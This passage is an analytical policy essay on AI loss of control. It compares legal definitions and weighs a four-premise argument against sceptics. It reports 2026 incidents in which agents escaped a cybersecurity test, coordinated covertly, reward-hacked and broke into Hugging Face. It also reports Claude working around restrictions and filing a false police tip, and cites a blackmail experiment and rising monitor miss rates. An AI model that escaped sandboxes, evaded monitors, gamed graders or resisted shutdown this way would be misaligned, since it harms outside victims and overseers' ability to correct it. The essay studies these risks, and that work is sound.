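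The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), from 2025, defines loss of control more broadly. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code covers the risk that humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss need not be permanent, since the Code treats irreversibility as something that can contribute to a risk, not as a requirement.

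The word "reliably" makes this definition very broad. Even an agent that follows its instructions 999 times in 1,000 would depart from them about five times a day if it took 5,000 actions a day. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, say the European definition arguably covers things that already happen. Their examples include a coding system that wiped a company's database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The Safety Report's definition would exclude this case because people easily regained control.

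California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on the most powerful models, lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as one way a "catastrophic risk" can arise. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this counts only if there is also a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists evading control as if it were enough by itself.

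SB 53 also sets a much lower threshold for "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. The law does not define "loss of control" there.

| Definition | Minimum severity | Permanence | Whose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* (2025) | None | No clear path to regaining control | Anyone's |
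| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | None in the definition | Regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Anyone's |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Significant impact on the EU market | Not required | That of "humans" |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Not required | The developer's or the user's |

A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would define loss of control more broadly than any of these. As Stix and colleagues quote it, an AI system is out of control if, among other things, it behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. Harm to humanity apparently appears only as part of the last item on the bill's list. A chatbot that answers in English when asked for French would therefore seem to count as out of control,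 so the definition is a poor guide to what governments should worry about.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but costs less than about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. "Bounded loss of control" causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic cost, and four of those 12 ended in extinction.

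The degrees are useful for sorting incidents, but the chart behind them has a flaw. It is meant to show severity and persistence separately, yet Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. A scenario that scores high on one must therefore score high on the other, so the chart cannot represent a problem that is permanent but mild. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

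### Resistance, dependence, misuse and theft

People use "loss of control" for several situations that have different causes and need different remedies.

In active loss of control, an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, such as concealing its actions or making itself difficult to shut down. A program that copies itself to another computer whenever its operator tries to close it is resisting control, even if it has no consciousness or malice. Researchers worry most that such behaviour could come from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developer intended. But a developer could also deliberately build a system to resist interference.

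In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions to an AI system until they can no longer take them back. This can happen without the system resisting anyone. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, it might happen because the decisions are too fast or complex to oversee, because people trust the system too much to check it, or because competitors force a company to delegate more than it would like. Part of the evidence comes from research on automation bias, the same tendency that leads officers to approve a computer's targets too readily.

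Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance its grid. It stops training engineers to do the job, and the experienced ones retire. Ten years later the off switch still works, but pressing it would black out the city because nobody knows how to run the grid without the AI. Delegating the work in the first year was not a loss of control, because the company could easily have reversed the decision. It may have lost that ability gradually, rather than on any particular day.

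This makes passive loss of control hard to fit into a definition based on incidents. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how older writing on AI safety treated loss of control mainly as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not. It contrasts this with "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over their economy and government as AI takes over their roles. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies such dependence on AI as accidental loss of control, along with groups of AI systems that interact too quickly for anyone to intervene.

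The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions passive loss only in a footnote to its chapter on loss of control and discusses similar scenarios elsewhere. Its definition of loss of control still seems to fit the electricity company, whose cost of regaining control is enormous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explicitly includes passive and active loss.

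Misuse differs from loss of control because somebody still controls the system. When a criminal uses a model to break into a bank, the harm comes from the model doing what he wants. But misuse can turn into loss of control. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* points out that one person with a sufficiently capable system might instruct it to resist interference and ignore all later requests, including that person's own. Some people might do this on principle. The same report quotes a founding figure of machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI.

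Stealing a model means copying the files that hold its weights, the numbers set by training. The developer keeps the original and controls it as well as before. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* uses a single term, "(self-)exfiltration", whether an outsider takes the weights or the model transfers them itself. That suits security engineers, who have to protect the same files either way. But the two cases are very different afterwards, because a thief can switch off the stolen copy, while a copy that got out by itself may have no operator.

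### Testing the definitions

Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals a model, which then follows the service's instructions. Both editions of the Safety Report exclude this from their definition of loss of control, because the system is not outside "anyone's control". SB 53 requires the model itself to evade control, which a stolen model has not done. It treats unauthorised access to weights as a separate kind of critical incident if someone dies or is injured. The European wording is less clear, because "humans" can still direct the model and shut it down, but they are not the people authorised to do so. A military officer might well call the theft a loss of control, since Stix and colleagues found that defence documents use the phrase for an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon. "Theft" better describes the developer's loss of exclusive possession of the model.

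Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and alter them. If strangers retrain such a model to remove its safeguards, the developer cannot recall or correct the copies. But each copy has an operator who can turn it off, so there is no loss of control in the Safety Report's sense. SB 53's phrase about evasion also fits poorly, because the developer gave up control voluntarily. The argument for loss of control is stronger under the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, because it generally uses "model" to cover all the versions that together create a risk, including those without safeguards, and nobody can shut them all down at once. If one of the strangers set a copy running with orders to spread and obey nobody, the case would change under every definition's test of control, though SB 53 would still require the risk of mass harm.

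An agent that obeys its user against its developer's rules is harder to classify under the Californian law. Suppose a developer forbids its agent to write malicious software, and a user tricks the agent into writing some by saying it is for a school project. Under the Safety Report's standard, this is misuse, because the user is in control. SB 53 refers to the control of the developer "or" the user, so evading the developer's control might be enough even if the user wanted the result. On the same reading, an agent that follows its developer's rules and refuses a user's request would be evading the user's control. A court would presumably not call a refusal "evading", but the wording does not settle whose instructions come first when the two conflict.

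The last case is agents that escape their test environment, act for days on other people's computers, and are then stopped by their developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the company Hugging Face. Observers called this the first real-world case of loss of control, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The immediate consequences were limited. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports a much shorter escape from a training environment.

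Whether such escapes count as loss of control depends on the definition. The 2026 Safety Report would exclude them if the agents were easy to stop. They fit the European definition much better, because for a time people could not reliably direct the agents. Under SB 53, the agents may have evaded their developer's control, but the risk is catastrophic only if it includes harm above the threshold. Stix and colleagues would probably call an escape with limited damage a deviation. None of these definitions sets a minimum duration, and an agent loose in a hospital's network for two days could do more damage than one that escaped permanently elsewhere.

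The word "ability" is also hard to apply to these cases. The developer may have had a working off switch throughout but, like the operator in Wiener's warning, not known that it needed to press it. *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, uses a better definition for such cases, based on whether a human operator can still "prevent or constrain undesired outcomes". An operator who has noticed nothing cannot do that. These cases are best described as a temporary loss of control, always with the word "temporary", since readers may otherwise assume that the agents are still out of control.

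### Developer control and human control over force

Developer control is a company's ability to direct, correct and shut down its AI model, whatever people use the model for. Human control over force is control over particular attacks, normally by a soldier or commander, who may know nothing about how the model works inside. The developer may be unaware of the attack.

The table uses the simplest version of human control, in which a person decides on each use of force. Many governments would accept less control over some weapons, such as a ship's automatic gun.

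| | A person decides each use of force | No person decides each use of force |
|---|---|---|
| Developer in control of the AI model | A pilot marks a howitzer and the drone flies into it. The developer can correct or disable the drone's software. | A drone searches ten square kilometres and attacks the howitzers it finds, exactly as its developer intended. The developer can still correct or disable its software. |
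| Developer not in control of the AI model | An army retrains a model with published weights to suggest targets. An officer with time to check them approves each strike. | An AI model that has escaped control operates armed drones. It selects the targets and blocks the commands that would stop it. |

Campaigners are concerned about the drone that searches for howitzers. In the army with the retrained model, by contrast, an officer controls each strike, but the original developer could not withdraw the model even if it wanted to.

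When a developer lacks control over an AI system, someone else may still control it. If the army with the retrained model let it choose targets without approval, the case would move into the same cell as the escaped model, but the army could still call off the drones. Only the escaped model would meet the Safety Report's definition. Armies may prefer developers to have little control over weapons in the field, since few air forces would want drones that a company could switch off during a battle. Once a weapon is in service, the army's ability to stop it matters more than the developer's.

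A person's approval is also weaker protection against an escaped model than the table suggests. Even without weapons, such a model could use access to a headquarters' computers to alter the pictures and reports that an officer sees. The officer could study every target carefully, approve each strike, and still kill the people the model had selected. The officer would formally decide each use of force, but would not be in control by Article 36's standard of meaningful human control, which requires accurate information about the target.

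Passive loss of control can produce a similar result even when the model follows instructions. If an army comes to depend on software to find targets and no longer has enough analysts to check them, its officers may keep approving strikes they cannot judge. The developer could still correct the software at any time. The army could also switch it off, but it would lose most of its ability to find targets.

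SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it does not cover the Pentagon's lawful use of an autonomous weapon, regardless of how many people the weapon kills. It would, however, cover a foreseeable risk that a frontier model would escape its developer's control, take over the same weapon and kill more than 50 people.

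## The argument that developers could lose control of their AI

The argument that developers could lose control of their AI has four premises:

1. AI models are becoming capable enough to act effectively against their developers' wishes.
2. Training can give models aims that nobody intended.
3. Developers give models enough access to computers and networks to act on those aims.
4. The people and software overseeing the models may fail to notice or stop them in time.

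If all four are true of one system at the same time, its developer may lose control of it. This conclusion is fairly modest, because it doesn't specify how long the loss would last or how much damage it would do. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a longer version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and estimated a 5% chance that events of this kind would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

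### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence on all four premises comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or communicate with each other, but they did both and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

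| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet against the rules |
| 5 July | Security staff begin responding to an outage that the agents caused, and later wipe the agents' message board without realising its significance |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and rebuild the message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
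| 13–19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own research network |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators connect the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its involvement |

METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, another independent group. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that METR counted 1,206 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages, and over 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis therefore left out the first signs in May and the last week of the break-in at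 OpenAI.

Accounts differ on who noticed first. The German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) says that OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face reported the break-in, while OpenAI credits its own monitoring. Hugging Face certainly discovered the attack on its own systems first, since it published the news three days before OpenAI's alert, though it did not yet know whose agents were responsible. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Hugging Face credited its own AI with a central part in spotting the attack and working out what had happened. OpenAI may well have found the activity inside its own network independently, but by then it had missed the attack on another company. It had also seen related behaviour in May, but the people who saw it did not convey its significance to the leaders of the July security response.

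The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They took full control of one server, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. At OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI said its products and customers' data were not affected.

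OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It quarantined the research model, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, tightened the isolation of its test computers and put more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning. It also briefly delayed GPT-6 Astra, its next major model. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, reports that Astra came out on 3 September, eight days after OpenAI published its findings, and was harder to monitor than earlier models. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, expresses concern that OpenAI confuses suppressing the symptoms of misalignment with reducing the misalignment itself.

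### Are the models capable enough?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests frontier models. On 29 November 2026, its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the risk that developers could lose control of their AI. Burnham cited the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the next day when he called for an international agreement on human control of AI.

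*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. With newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, which raises growth over a year from almost threefold to more than fivefold. The strongest models since then have improved even faster.

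AISI's hardest test so far uses a mock company network called Zero Energy. Unlike most such tests, it contains no deliberate weakness for the model to find, and its design passed a security review, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was similar in scale to Sol, so models now on sale are probably much better at breaking into networks than the ones that got into Hugging Face.

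The obvious objection is that AISI told the models to attack and turned off their cyber safeguards, so the test shows what they can do but not whether they are inclined to do it. Defenders can also use AI, as Hugging Face did. Breaking into a company is also easier than staying out of control afterwards, because a frontier model runs on expensive specialised chips whose owners can unplug them. A runaway copy would have to keep finding such machines and using them without their owners noticing. The first premise is therefore well supported for a temporary loss of control, but much less so for a permanent one.

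### How training can produce unintended aims

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can measure only a stand-in for what the developer wants. In OpenAI's classic example of what researchers call reward hacking, a program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling to collect the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race.

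Training can make reward hacking habitual. If a model passes a coding task by finding a hidden answer file, and the grader does not detect this, training makes the model more likely to look for hidden files next time. OpenAI found signs of this when it reviewed one of the training runs that produced the research model. Attempts to find hidden files, inspect system settings and test the limits of the tools became more common during the run, and training reinforced them.

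No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they had read about the test online and reasoned that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for proper solutions. OpenAI's grader checked only the answers, so the attack gained them nothing.

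Agents also adopted aims from each other. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then told it to proceed, with a six-minute deadline.

Controlled experiments show that training can have wider effects than the trainer expects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same code but the user had asked for insecure code for a class. The model therefore seems to have generalised from the apparent deceit, not from the code itself.

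Critics can reply that "aim" overstates what happened in July, because the agents were trying to pass a test, and better graders and a way to give up on impossible tasks might have prevented it. This is a fair description of the cause, but it offers little reassurance, because developers set millions of tasks and cannot check every grader, and a break-in does much the same harm to a company whatever the model's reason. The behaviour also outlasted individual agents. According to Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026), agents justified the "sacrifice" of some agents to help the "collective", and handed their work on to two later generations that operated undetected for weeks.

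The July evidence does not show a model with a stable, long-term goal of its own, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The most alarming scenarios usually depend on a model having such a goal. The second premise is therefore only partly established. Training does produce behaviour nobody wanted, but the claim that it produces lasting goals is still speculative.

### How much access do the models have?

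AI companies give their models extensive access because they use them to build the next models. The British letter, which the Prime Minister's Office published on 30 November, contains figures on this. A summary by ai-monitor gives several of them, but these are second-hand and therefore less reliable than the passages that news agencies quoted.

By that account, AI models now lead 26% of Anthropic's research and development while people only supervise, up from under 1% in February. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform. At OpenAI, each researcher directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work for every day they work themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. The agents complete almost half of multi-hour research tasks without human help.

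The companies supplied these numbers themselves, and "leading" research has no standard meaning. Anthropic's figure does not mean that AI runs a quarter of the company. AISI's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter, says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But as AI does more of the work, each generation of models has more influence on the next. An agent that helps write training tasks or monitoring software could pass on an unnoticed flaw to its successor, which might then have to check for that same flaw.

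The companies have a strong reason to continue. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, broadly accepts these findings in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White also concedes that the company's redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

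AISI's directors wrote that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Such self-improvement would strengthen the third premise, because a model that develops its successor unaided needs access to everything the task requires. The timing is very uncertain, and AISI's primer gives reasons why progress could slow down as well as speed up.

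The main objection to the third premise is that developers choose how much access to give their AI. Security engineers follow a principle called least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. A developer that applied it strictly could let an agent edit one file without giving it access to the rest of the network. This would help a lot, but the July incident shows that it is difficult to get right. OpenAI had decided that the agents should not have internet access or a way to talk to each other, but they obtained both. Strict limits also slow research down, so a company that adopts them may fall behind competitors that do not.

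### Would anyone notice and stop them?

Developers rely mainly on three kinds of oversight, all of which have weaknesses. They test a model before using it, read the reasoning it writes out while working, and monitor what its agents do.

Testing works only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. According to ai-monitor's account of the letter, GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. If so, only about 15% of the runs show how the model behaves when it has not recognised a test. The model may still behave well in ordinary use, but good results in these tests are weak evidence that it does.

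However, AI systems that recognise a test do not always behave well. The agents in the July incident broke into Hugging Face because they knew they were in a test. Tests can also still find problems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, before its release, Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. Everything in that test was simulated, and the safeguards designed to block such activity were off.

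Outside testing also depends on the companies' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI.

Reading a model's written reasoning has been one of the most useful ways to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI used it to reconstruct what its agents had done, but it is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning shows. When testers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

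Monitoring is hard to do at scale. According to ai-monitor, Anthropic's automatic system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The blog does not give the period. Most flags are presumably false alarms, so the low number is not damning by itself. But when people read so few records, their check is in practice only as good as the software that sorts them. If 100 of the flagged records were serious, reviewers who picked 50 at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of them, while reviewers with software that reliably put the worst cases at the top would see almost only serious ones.

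Monitoring software also makes mistakes. According to ai-monitor's description of the letter, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known rule violations when it monitored another model, and 51% when it could also see that model's written reasoning. The reasoning may have made the monitor less accurate because it contained plausible excuses.

The best objection to the fourth premise is that a monitor does not have to catch everything. An attack usually takes many steps. If it required five violations and the monitor had an independent 19% chance of missing each one, the whole attack would go unnoticed only about once in 4,000 attempts. At a 51% miss rate, it would go unnoticed about once in 29. But the chances are not independent, because a monitor that misses a trick once will probably miss it again. Somebody also has to act on the warning, and in May a team at OpenAI saw the problem but this did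 not lead to an adequate response.

In the passage that The Straits Times quotes, AISI's directors wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This claim is weaker than saying the techniques will fail. It puts the burden of proof on the companies, which seems right since they are choosing to build such systems.

### The other disclosures of 2026

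OpenAI's case was the most serious of several. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

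In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did no harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026). The delay matters more to the argument than the tip, because a developer that takes two months to find a harmless action could take as long to find a dangerous one.

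Anthropic had already reviewed its records in September. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that the company found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Most of the transcripts came from work in which this was unlikely, so the four cases do not imply a rate of about one in 120 million runs. The same outside contractor had built all four evaluations, which suggests that the test setup contributed substantially.

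On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's own research systems during a routine test. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had run one security challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs (about 8%) an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the activity within roughly an hour of discovering it. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safety filters, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. The incident does show that the behaviour can occur outside OpenAI's computers.

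Nobody knows how many cases remain undisclosed. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether OpenAI would have disclosed the attack if law enforcement had not already been investigating it. Irwin gives some grounds for suspicion. In September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had broken into a German website in May and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these are probably trivial, and calculating a rate would require knowing the total number of agent runs.

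### The sceptics' case

The best-known sceptical account is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adopted them slowly. They argue that people can make an AI system more capable while limiting its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They doubt that anyone would give an AI system great power before it had proved itself in less important work.

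Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can cause harm, and they recommend defences that would work even if a model's aims were wrong, such as giving the model only the access it needs, monitoring it, and designing systems to fail safely. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and fear that policies designed around it would concentrate AI in a few hands and make society less resilient.

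The events of 2026 weaken one part of this case. Slow adoption by hospitals, banks and governments gives little protection against trouble that starts inside the developer's laboratory. If the share of research that AI leads at Anthropic did rise from under 1% to 26% in less than a year, the laboratories have adopted AI very quickly. The July agents also started with little power and gained more by exploiting weaknesses. The line between capability and power is therefore less firm than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, at least for models that are good at breaking into computers.

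Their recommendations are much better supported. Isolation, restricted access and quick detection would have prevented or shortened most of these incidents without anyone having to solve misalignment. The damage was limited, and ordinary security investigators worked out what had happened.

#### Were the tests contrived?

Other sceptics doubt the experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, compare research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers who hoped to find language read too much into the apes' signs, relied on striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in reports of AI models plotting against people. They ask for clear hypotheses, control conditions and less language that attributes human motives to software.

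Anthropic's blackmail experiment of 2025 shows why people find such tests contrived. A model working for a fictional company read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately written the story to leave the model few other options, and reported no cases of such behaviour in real use. The model may have been continuing the story in the way that thousands of thrillers in its training data would.

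This is harder to say about the Hugging Face incident, because the victim and the servers were real and nobody wrote a story in which agents attacked another company. Summerfield and colleagues' standards are still useful for interpreting it. Muncaster quotes Julie Nicholson, of the IT company Advania UK, who was struck by "how human the AI agent's behavior became". But journalists and investigators picked vivid words like "swarm" and "sacrifice" out of tens of thousands of messages, and a model trained on human writing will produce dramatic phrases whatever is causing its behaviour. The counts of agents, messages and servers are therefore better evidence than the quotations.

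A narrower version of the objection still stands, which is that models may be much safer in ordinary work than in the tests that made the news. The most serious incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, in which people had told the models to break into something and had relaxed the safeguards. Anthropic's October disclosure weakens this objection slightly because it included internal use as well as tests, but the actions it described had little effect.

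#### AI gone rogue, or bad security?

Many security professionals think the companies were careless. Cris Thomas, of the security company Semgrep, told Muncaster that "the AI didn't rent the servers, design the experiment, lower the guardrails" or decide to continue after the warning signs, and that humans did these things. *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, similarly treats the incidents as systemic failures that call for regulation.

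Most of this is true, and OpenAI concedes much of it. Axios quotes the company as writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Talk of rogue AI can also be convenient for a company because it draws attention away from the managers who approved the test.

But this reading is compatible with the four-premise argument, whose last two premises are about human decisions and human failures. The disagreement is mainly over the remedy. If bad security were the whole explanation, fixing the known weaknesses should have been enough. OpenAI did this in early July by closing off a route the agents had used, removing exposed credentials and rebuilding the affected service, but the agents were back on the internet the day the rebuilding finished. Better security would still have helped, but the people responsible for it now face an adversary that is already inside their systems,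 runs in hundreds of copies and does not get tired. It is reasonable to want models that do not try to break out, as well as stronger security.

Thomas's reading is strongest on responsibility. A company that runs a dangerous test should answer for the result, even if nobody expected the software to behave as it did. The question quickly became political. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified on 30 September at a U.S. Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). In Britain, the chair of a parliamentary committee had already asked whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

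#### What would still have to happen

The 2026 incidents do least to weaken the objection that a loss of control may not be permanent. In the incidents at Hugging Face and AISI, people found the agents and began stopping them once they knew what to look for. No frontier model is confirmed to have kept itself running on outside computers after its developer tried to shut it down. A sceptic can reasonably say that the incidents resemble laboratory accidents more than the beginning of a takeover.

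A supporter of the argument can answer that these were the weaker models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the network that its successor beat 12 times out of 12, and AISI's findings suggest that the successors are also harder to monitor. Whether this leads to a permanent loss of control depends on whether oversight improves as fast as the models do. AISI's directors told Burnham that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but added that they were "highly uncertain". Outsiders now learn about unauthorised actions by agents mostly after something has gone wrong. Developers could help reduce the uncertainty by publishing how often agents attempt such actions per thousand hours of ordinary work, how long it takes to detect them, and whether they continue after an order to stop.

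## How the public and AI summits describe the two risks

Governments recognise a risk in roughly four steps. They name it, define it closely enough that an outsider could say whether an event counts, commit to action that others can check, and fund that action or make it law. They have taken all four steps on chemical weapons, which they defined in a treaty, promised to destroy and pay inspectors to look for. The international AI summits came close to the third step on loss of control over AI in 2024, then retreated. The summits' main texts have never named autonomous weapons.

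### What four summits agreed about control

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration states that substantial risks may arise from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It does not define "issues of control", which could mean a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a system that nobody can stop. The governments resolved to support a network of safety research and to meet again, but promised no money in the text.

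At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more detailed statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both. The ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Testers can look for each of these behaviours. The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which the risk would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024).

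In the Seoul statement, ministers saw their role as setting up rules for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. That limit has looked like a larger gap since July 2026, because such rules could have missed the unreleased research model behind most of the break-in at Hugging Face.

At Seoul, companies agreed to assess risks, define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. This was a stronger commitment than the governments' own. But *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that several of the companies had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised.

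In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They praised the previous summits' work on safety but did not mention loss of control or the thresholds planned at Seoul. The omission was odd because the first full *International AI Safety Report* had given governments a definition of loss of control only weeks earlier.

The retreat was complete at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, whose declaration does not contain the words "control", "oversight", "risk" or "safety" but uses "voluntary" ten times. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries that endorsed it, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the companies' new commitments were to publish data on how people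 use AI and to test models in more languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told her that people had discussed loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not mention it.

The table grades the texts on loss of control. It includes the British proposal described below.

| Text | Named | Defined | Commitment | Money or law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
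| Bletchley (2023) | Yes, as "issues of control" | No | Research and more meetings | None |
| Seoul ministers (2024) | Yes, as evading oversight | Partly, by examples | A plan to propose risk thresholds | None |
| Paris (2025) | No | No | None | None |
| New Delhi (2026) | No | No | None | None |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Yes | Partly | Not yet agreed | British money only |

### Why the emphasis moved

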